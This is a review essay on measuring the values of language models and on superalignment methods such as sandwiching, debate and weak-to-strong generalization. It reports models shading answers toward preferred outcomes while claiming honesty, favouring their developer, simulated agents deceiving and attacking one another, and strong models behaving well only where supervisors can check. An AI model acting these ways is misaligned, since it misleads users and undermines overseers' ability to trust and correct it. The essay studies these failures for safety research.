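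The report's results also support the case for harder tests. Most advanced models score above 90 on the static safety benchmark, where the small Phi-3-Medium scores higher than o3-mini. On the generated moral foundations items, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores only 68.36.

The report is undated, and the newest models it names, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came out in early 2025. A platform meant to evolve with the models needs regular updates to keep its main advantage over a static benchmark.

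It is less clear how well the scores predict behaviour. The paper's main example is a question about whether experiential learning is better than traditional teaching. O3-mini, which scores high on self-direction and stimulation, answered in favour of experiential learning. DeepSeek-R1, which leans towards conformity, answered in favour of standardised instruction, and Yi recalls that its answer mentioned that exams are still traditional. Yao and colleagues write that such "obvious value-behavior correlations" validate the results. The findings report uses the same example but says that the correlations "remain weak". In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, other researchers ranked models' values using a different set of questions and found that the rankings sometimes, but not consistently, predicted behaviour.

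Yao and colleagues also ran a user study. The preprint reports 15 participants, of whom six were researchers in AI safety and alignment, five worked in other areas of AI and four came from outside the field. The published version reports 20. Participants tried the platform and some existing safety benchmarks, then rated it on a seven-point scale. They generally found it useful and more informative than the alternatives. Both versions of the paper report a score of 81.5 on a standard usability scale. The study can show that people understand and like the platform, but not whether a benevolence score of 70 reflects anything stable about a model, since participants had no independent measure to compare it with. Testing that would require checking whether the scores predict what models do in new situations.

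### Do human value theories fit models?

Psychologists usually validate a test item by checking that people's answers to it match their scores on an established questionnaire. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, applied this standard to texts with value labels. They asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts and correlated the ratings with those people's measured values. The correlations matched the labels for only 10% of the items they sampled from the FULCRA dataset. ValEval's Schwartz examples come largely from FULCRA. Annotators relabelled them, but the new labels are also judgements of which values a text appears to express.

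The labels may still be correct. Nearly everyone agrees with a refusal to help hire a hitman, whether or not they rank security highly, so agreement with the refusal cannot correlate strongly with security, even though the refusal plainly supports security. Similarly, if almost any well-trained model refuses such a request, the refusal is weak evidence of how the model ranks security against other values, and dilemmas that set values against each other are more informative.

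*Value Portrait* introduces a benchmark limited to items that correlate with people's values. Models rate how similar each response is to their own thoughts. The benchmark's items have better psychometric support than ValEval's, but it relies on self-report, which Yao and colleagues object to.

A deeper worry is that values may be related to one another differently in models than in people. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, gave a questionnaire to two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, while varying the roles the models played and adjusting features inside the networks. From the answers, they mapped which values tended to change when others did, and compared this map with one that GPT-4o had drawn from Schwartz's theory. When they changed Gemma's role to shift one value, the values their map marked as dependent on it changed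 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those marked by the theory-based map.

The difference is real but limited. The models are small, the 17 values are not Schwartz's ten, and the "human" structure comes from GPT-4o's interpretation of a theory, not from data on people. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also provides contrary evidence. It identifies patterns of activity inside several Qwen and Llama models that distinguish responses expressing a value from those that don't. The relationships between these patterns reproduce the correlations between values that Schwartz's theory describes.

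Yao and colleagues accept that human values may not transfer neatly to AI, and this is why the platform includes a value system derived from models. Pablo Biedma and others, including Yi and Xie but not Yao, built it in 2024 by applying to models the methods that psychologists use to find the structure of human traits. It has three dimensions, each with two parts:

| Dimension | Parts | Typical words |
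|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competence, user-oriented | Accuracy, efficiency |
| Character | Social, idealistic | Empathy, kindness |
| Integrity | Professional, ethical | Fairness, transparency |

This response is sensible because it doesn't assume that a model has anything like hedonism. But the list closely resembles the helpful, honest and harmless standard that developers train towards, so it may reflect how models have learned to describe a good assistant more than what guides their behaviour. Still, one suggestive finding is that models score higher on the user-oriented part of competence than on self-competence. The team warns that this tendency to please users could encourage flattery and made-up answers.

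Values can also influence an answer without appearing in it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of black spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or lower, and to a bad cause otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million in its reasoning, then 48 and 41 million, and finally answered 36 million, while describing its answer as honest. Claude models also gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI.

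These results support the team's view that researchers should study what models do. They also expose a limit of evaluators like CLAVE, which assess one response at a time. Nothing in the answer "36 million" expresses a value. Betley and colleagues detected the bias only by reversing the terms of the bet and comparing the answers, so a benchmark would need pairs of prompts to find it.

### Values in groups of agents

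In *Human Values Matter* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, including Yao, Yi and Xie, tested whether changing the values of AI agents (models that take actions as well as write text) changes what happens in a group of them. Their simulation, CIVA, begins with 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o, who work in three shared factories. Each resident needs about one unit of resources a day to survive. Residents can send messages, look for better workplaces, give resources away or attack one another.

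A factory with n workers and a maximum output C produces

C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

units a day, which its workers share equally. More workers raise the total, but with diminishing returns once there are more than six. The three factories can produce at most 25 units between them, so even perfect coordination would barely feed the starting population.

The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one of Schwartz's values at a time. Removing benevolence or security quickly led to collapse, and emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Removing tradition produced a brief boom and made the community somewhat more stable. Some effects were abrupt, such as the change in outcome once about a quarter of the residents had lost benevolence.

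Individual behaviour also changed. Emphasising power correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for each), and in one run without benevolence, an agent sent reassuring messages to a weaker neighbour before attacking it. Less intuitively, benevolence correlated with more sycophancy (0.79), and power with somewhat more cooperation (0.67).

Because the researchers changed the agents' values, this is better causal evidence than a correlation between scores and behaviour. The setting favours cooperative values, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because scarcity means the agents need each other's help to survive. GPT-5 identified the behaviours and may share biases with the GPT-4o agents. The harder problem is that the values came from prompts. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found that prompted values and values learned in training overlap only partly inside the network, and that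 the part specific to prompts strengthens obedience to instructions in general. An agent told to disregard benevolence may therefore behave differently from one that has little benevolence after training, and the Value Compass Benchmarks try to measure trained values.

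## Aligning systems more capable than people

The methods described so far need people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Annotators with training in psychology corrected the *Value FULCRA* labels, and native speakers compared CAReDiO's answers with the alternatives. Such checks would become unreliable for a system far more capable than its judges. Researchers call the alignment of these systems superalignment. Yao has co-written two papers on it, both led by HyunJin Kim of Sungkyunkwan University. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to supervise such systems. In a position paper from March 2025, revised in February 2026, Kim's team argues that superalignment research should advance now and proposes a way to do it.

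### Three kinds of AI and two goals

The survey defines three kinds of AI by comparing a system's performance on a task, A(T), with human performance, H(T).

| Kind | Definition |
|---|---|
| Narrow | Good at one task, usually with A(T) ≤ H(T), though chess programs exceed people; worse than people at everything else |
| General | A(T) = H(T) for every task |
| Superintelligent | A(T) far above H(T) for every task |

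Real systems have more uneven abilities than the three definitions describe. A system that outperforms mathematicians but makes a poor office assistant fits none of them. The supervision problem also arises task by task, because people can no longer judge a system's work on a task once it is far enough ahead of them at that task. Superalignment therefore matters before any system meets the third definition.

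This helps the authors' case, since they consider superintelligence remote. In December 2024 they called it "far from current AI capabilities", and in the revised abstract of June 2026 Kim, Ryu and colleagues still placed it "far beyond current AI capabilities". In the survey, they answer the objection that the work is therefore premature by arguing that AI could develop faster than people can respond, which would leave no time for correction.

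The survey takes its definition of superalignment, "supervising, controlling, and governing artificial superintelligence systems", from *What is superalignment?*, an IBM explainer by Jonker and McGrath. The survey divides the task into supervision, which means producing training signals good enough to keep making the system more helpful and competent, and governance, which means keeping its behaviour harmless and in line with human values. Kim and colleagues hold that the two have to develop together, because progress on supervision alone would make a system more powerful without making it safer.

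### Scalable oversight

Superalignment grew out of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily or cheaply judge. The survey states the aim as

E[Align(B(A, X, S), O)] ≥ τ.

Here B is the behaviour of system A on input X after training with supervision signals S. Align measures how well that behaviour fits the objective O, and τ is the lowest acceptable score. The average covers all the inputs the system is likely to receive.

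An average is a weak standard for a powerful system. If 999 responses score 1 and one disastrous response scores 0, the average is 0.999. The formula also presupposes a way to compute Align, although measuring alignment is the hard part when the system knows more than its judges.

In 2024 the survey sorted the methods into four groups: weak-to-strong generalization, debate, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and sandwiching. The 2026 revision has three: sandwiching, self-enhancement, and weak-to-strong generalization. Debate and AI feedback both fit naturally under self-enhancement, since AI systems supply much of the supervision in each. The revision also discusses the methods' limits in terms of possibility and impossibility, which is useful because the 2024 text mixed limits that more computing power could remove with limits that may be permanent.

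### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests oversight methods on today's models by using tasks that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts.

1. Non-experts work with the model on a task they do not fully understand, and adjust how they use it until they are satisfied.
2. Experts, who have taken no part so far, grade the result.
3. Researchers use the grades to improve the method of oversight, and the non-experts try again.

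In the survey's example, non-experts scored 66.0 alone and the model 65.6, but together they scored 78.0. People working with a model can therefore do better than either could alone, even on questions the people could not have answered themselves.

Kim and colleagues identify the need for experts as the main limitation. For existing models, this is a matter of cost. No human expert would be more capable than a superintelligent system, so researchers could test an oversight method in advance but could not grade the final result in the same way.

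### Self-enhancement

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human raters in RLHF with a feedback model. This model compares responses, often using written principles, as in Constitutional AI. The other stages are the same, including a penalty that keeps the main model from moving too far from its starting point.

This removes the shortage of human labels, but any bias in the feedback model carries over to the model it trains. The survey also cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that plain fine-tuning on high-quality answers can beat AI feedback. AI feedback did better only when the base model was strong and the feedback model differed in ability from the model that wrote the training answers. If the advantage depends on having a better feedback model, it will be hard to reproduce for the most capable system available.

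There may also be a more permanent limit. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a proof that recursive curation, in which selected outputs repeatedly feed back into training, cannot achieve diversity, fairness and stability all at once. Giving up diversity would be a serious loss for a group that wants models to respect many cultures.

Debate uses a second AI system to help the judge:

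1. Two systems receive the same question and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns to defend their own answer and criticise the other.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the more convincing side.

The debate is zero-sum. The method relies on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully, so honesty should be the best strategy. The judge can then follow an argument without having to find the answer.

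The evidence on debate is mixed. Kenton and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, found that weak judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, and better still when they could read the source article themselves. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters helped non-expert judges, but their debaters could show the judge verified evidence.

Kim's team ran a debate experiment for the position paper. When a stronger model argued for the misleading side, the judge's accuracy fell from 62.19% to 60.31%. In another comparison, a stronger judge raised accuracy from 67.47% to 74.37%. The first change is so small that chance could explain it unless the test had thousands of questions. The second is larger but less encouraging than it looks, because superalignment concerns the case in which nobody can supply a stronger judge. The paper also draws a conclusion about human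 supervisors, which the experiment would need human judges to support, but all its judges were language models. People have different weaknesses from models. They get tired and favour what they already believe, but they can also stop the debate and look something up.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers at OpenAI introduced this approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A weak model stands in for people and a strong one for a future system.

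1. Researchers train the weak model on questions with correct answers.
2. The weak model labels new questions and makes some mistakes.
3. The strong model trains on those labels without seeing the correct answers.
4. Researchers compare both models with the correct answers.

The strong student model consistently outperforms its teacher. It has already learned a lot in pre-training, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. A student that copied every label would also copy every mistake, so it can only improve on the teacher by disagreeing with it. Some of the theory reviewed in *Beyond the Black Box* uses the size of this disagreement to estimate how much the student can outperform the teacher.

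When a student model disagrees with its teacher, it may be correcting an error or making a new one. Researchers can tell which in an experiment because they kept the correct answers, but supervisors of a superintelligent system would have no such answers. The two are even harder to tell apart when the disagreement is about values, since a student that departs from its teacher's moral judgement may have understood the principle better or abandoned it.

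Kim and colleagues also report that results vary between tasks, that strong models can overfit to the weak labels, and that much of the work uses small models or yes-or-no classification. They describe research in which a strong model behaved well in areas its weak supervisor understood and badly in areas the supervisor did not. They know of no method that fully prevents this.

One proposed improvement is to train a slightly stronger model first, use it to supervise the next, and continue in small steps. This keeps each teacher close to its student in capability, but errors can accumulate. If each step preserved 95% of the previous model's good behaviour and nothing restored the rest, about 60% would remain after ten steps. Another proposal is to combine several weak supervisors with different specialisms. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also suggests this, as well as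 merging weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight.

### Capacity, capability and the alternating loop

The position paper distinguishes a model's capacity, the knowledge and skill it has internalised, from its capability, how well it performs. Capability can fall short of capacity, and Kim's team defines superalignment as closing that gap. If a model has learned enough mathematics to solve 90 problems out of 100 but solves only 60, superalignment would enable it to solve the other 30 as well.

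The definition needs an addition to cover values, because a model's capacity includes knowledge of how to cause harm, and people don't want it to perform better at that. The team therefore separates task competence (doing well what one is told to do) from value conformity (doing what one ought to do), and uses a utility function to score what is worth achieving. Nobody knows exactly how wide the gap is, because when a model fails at a problem, an observer can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or isn't using it.

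Two claims support the call to start now: superalignment is achievable, and it is necessary for creating superintelligence as well as for making it safe. The second claim is convincing for competence, because a system that cannot use what it knows will not outperform people at everything. It is much less convincing for conformity, since a system could use all its knowledge very effectively to pursue aims that people reject.

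The team proposes to improve competence and conformity in alternation:

1. Raise the system's competence by a limited step.
2. Expose the resulting risks in a controlled setting.
3. Align the system to deal with them.
4. Set the next step in competence and repeat.

This is more sensible than building the most capable system possible and aligning it afterwards, when people may no longer be able to judge it. It is also more practical than waiting for a complete theory of alignment, because each round gives researchers a real system to study.

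But the loop only works if step 2 reveals risks before they become dangerous. A system that behaves well where its supervisors can check, like the strong models in the weak-to-strong research, would pass step 2 and go on to the next increase in competence. Some risks may also appear only outside the laboratory, when many copies of a system interact or people come to depend on it. Limited steps reduce the danger, but how small they must be depends on the system's hidden capacity, which nobody can measure well.

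Searching more actively for risks would help. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a system with an attacker that writes queries to expose a model's weaknesses, a critic that explains what is wrong with the responses, and a learner that improves from the criticism. The paper defines superalignment more narrowly, as learning efficiently from unreliable labels when a task is too complex for experts to annotate, and this definition does not specify what the labels should reward.

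Kim's team addresses that question inconsistently. They assume one utility function that is good for everyone, yet describe their framework as neutral between universal and cultural values. If people rank security and self-direction differently, any single function must give each person's ranking some weight. The choice of weights matters because, as the Value Compass Benchmarks show, changing the formula that combines scores can change which model comes first. A neutral framework would have to leave the function open, as BaseAlign does with its target vector, or include a fair procedure for choosing it.

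### Checking a proof and checking values

The position paper's running example of a task beyond human supervision is proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

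People verified the proof in about a day. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. AI-written Lean code needs four further tests, which Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out eight days before the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof passed them all. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for a model's values.

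| Test | The Riemann proof | A model's values |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | Experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library | Developers choose a target, and people disagree about it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result | Others can repeat a published test if they have access to the model |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed an exact match | An evaluator such as CLAVE estimates the match and makes mistakes |
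| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted it | Tests cover a sample of situations |

Nobody had to trust Claude or understand its reasoning. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so even malicious code hidden in the original could not have affected them. Superalignment needs this kind of supervision, in which a weaker party reliably checks the work of a stronger one. The paper's example therefore no longer illustrates a task beyond supervision, at least for checking whether the answer is right.

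Nothing comparable exists for value conformity. The closest substitutes are benchmarks for particular failures. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that many failures, such as deception, have public benchmarks, while problems like scalable oversight are much harder to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that reduced ten such failures, but calls the tests "only proxies" for misalignment in real use. It also does not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which the next round of Kim's loop would involve.

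The reaction to the proof illustrates the difference between competence and conformity. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that no human understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and that AI companies now control a powerful instrument of research. Lean can settle whether the proof is correct, but not whether this is a good way to do mathematics.

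The contrast also creates a problem for the alternating loop. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers can be checked automatically and exactly, but for values they have only noisy estimates. Competence in checkable fields is therefore likely to rise faster than conformity, and developers would have to slow it deliberately to keep the two at the same pace. This is a strong reason to work on conformity now, but the loop gives developers no incentive to wait for conformity to catch up.

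### The case for co-alignment

Yi Zeng and colleagues question whether alignment should only mean adapting AI to people. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), they agree with Kim's team that methods such as RLHF will fail once a system surpasses human understanding. They propose combining external oversight with "intrinsic proactive superalignment", in which the system itself comes to care about human well-being. Their long-term aim is a society in which people and AI adapt to each other.

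The two positions are closer than their names suggest. In arguing for intrinsic values in 2023, Yao also held that feedback on individual behaviours is not enough, and Kim's team wants governance to make systems inherently safe as well as to constrain them. They differ over the reference point for alignment. In the alternating loop, people align the system with human values, while co-alignment allows that human values may also change through contact with AI.

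Human values change, so a fixed target would become outdated. But a highly capable system could influence the people who judge it. If people and the system agreed more after ten years, researchers would have to find out whether the system had moved towards human values or persuaded people to accept its own. The loop avoids some of this difficulty by treating human values as the standard in each round, but its designers would still need to update that standard without letting the system determine it.
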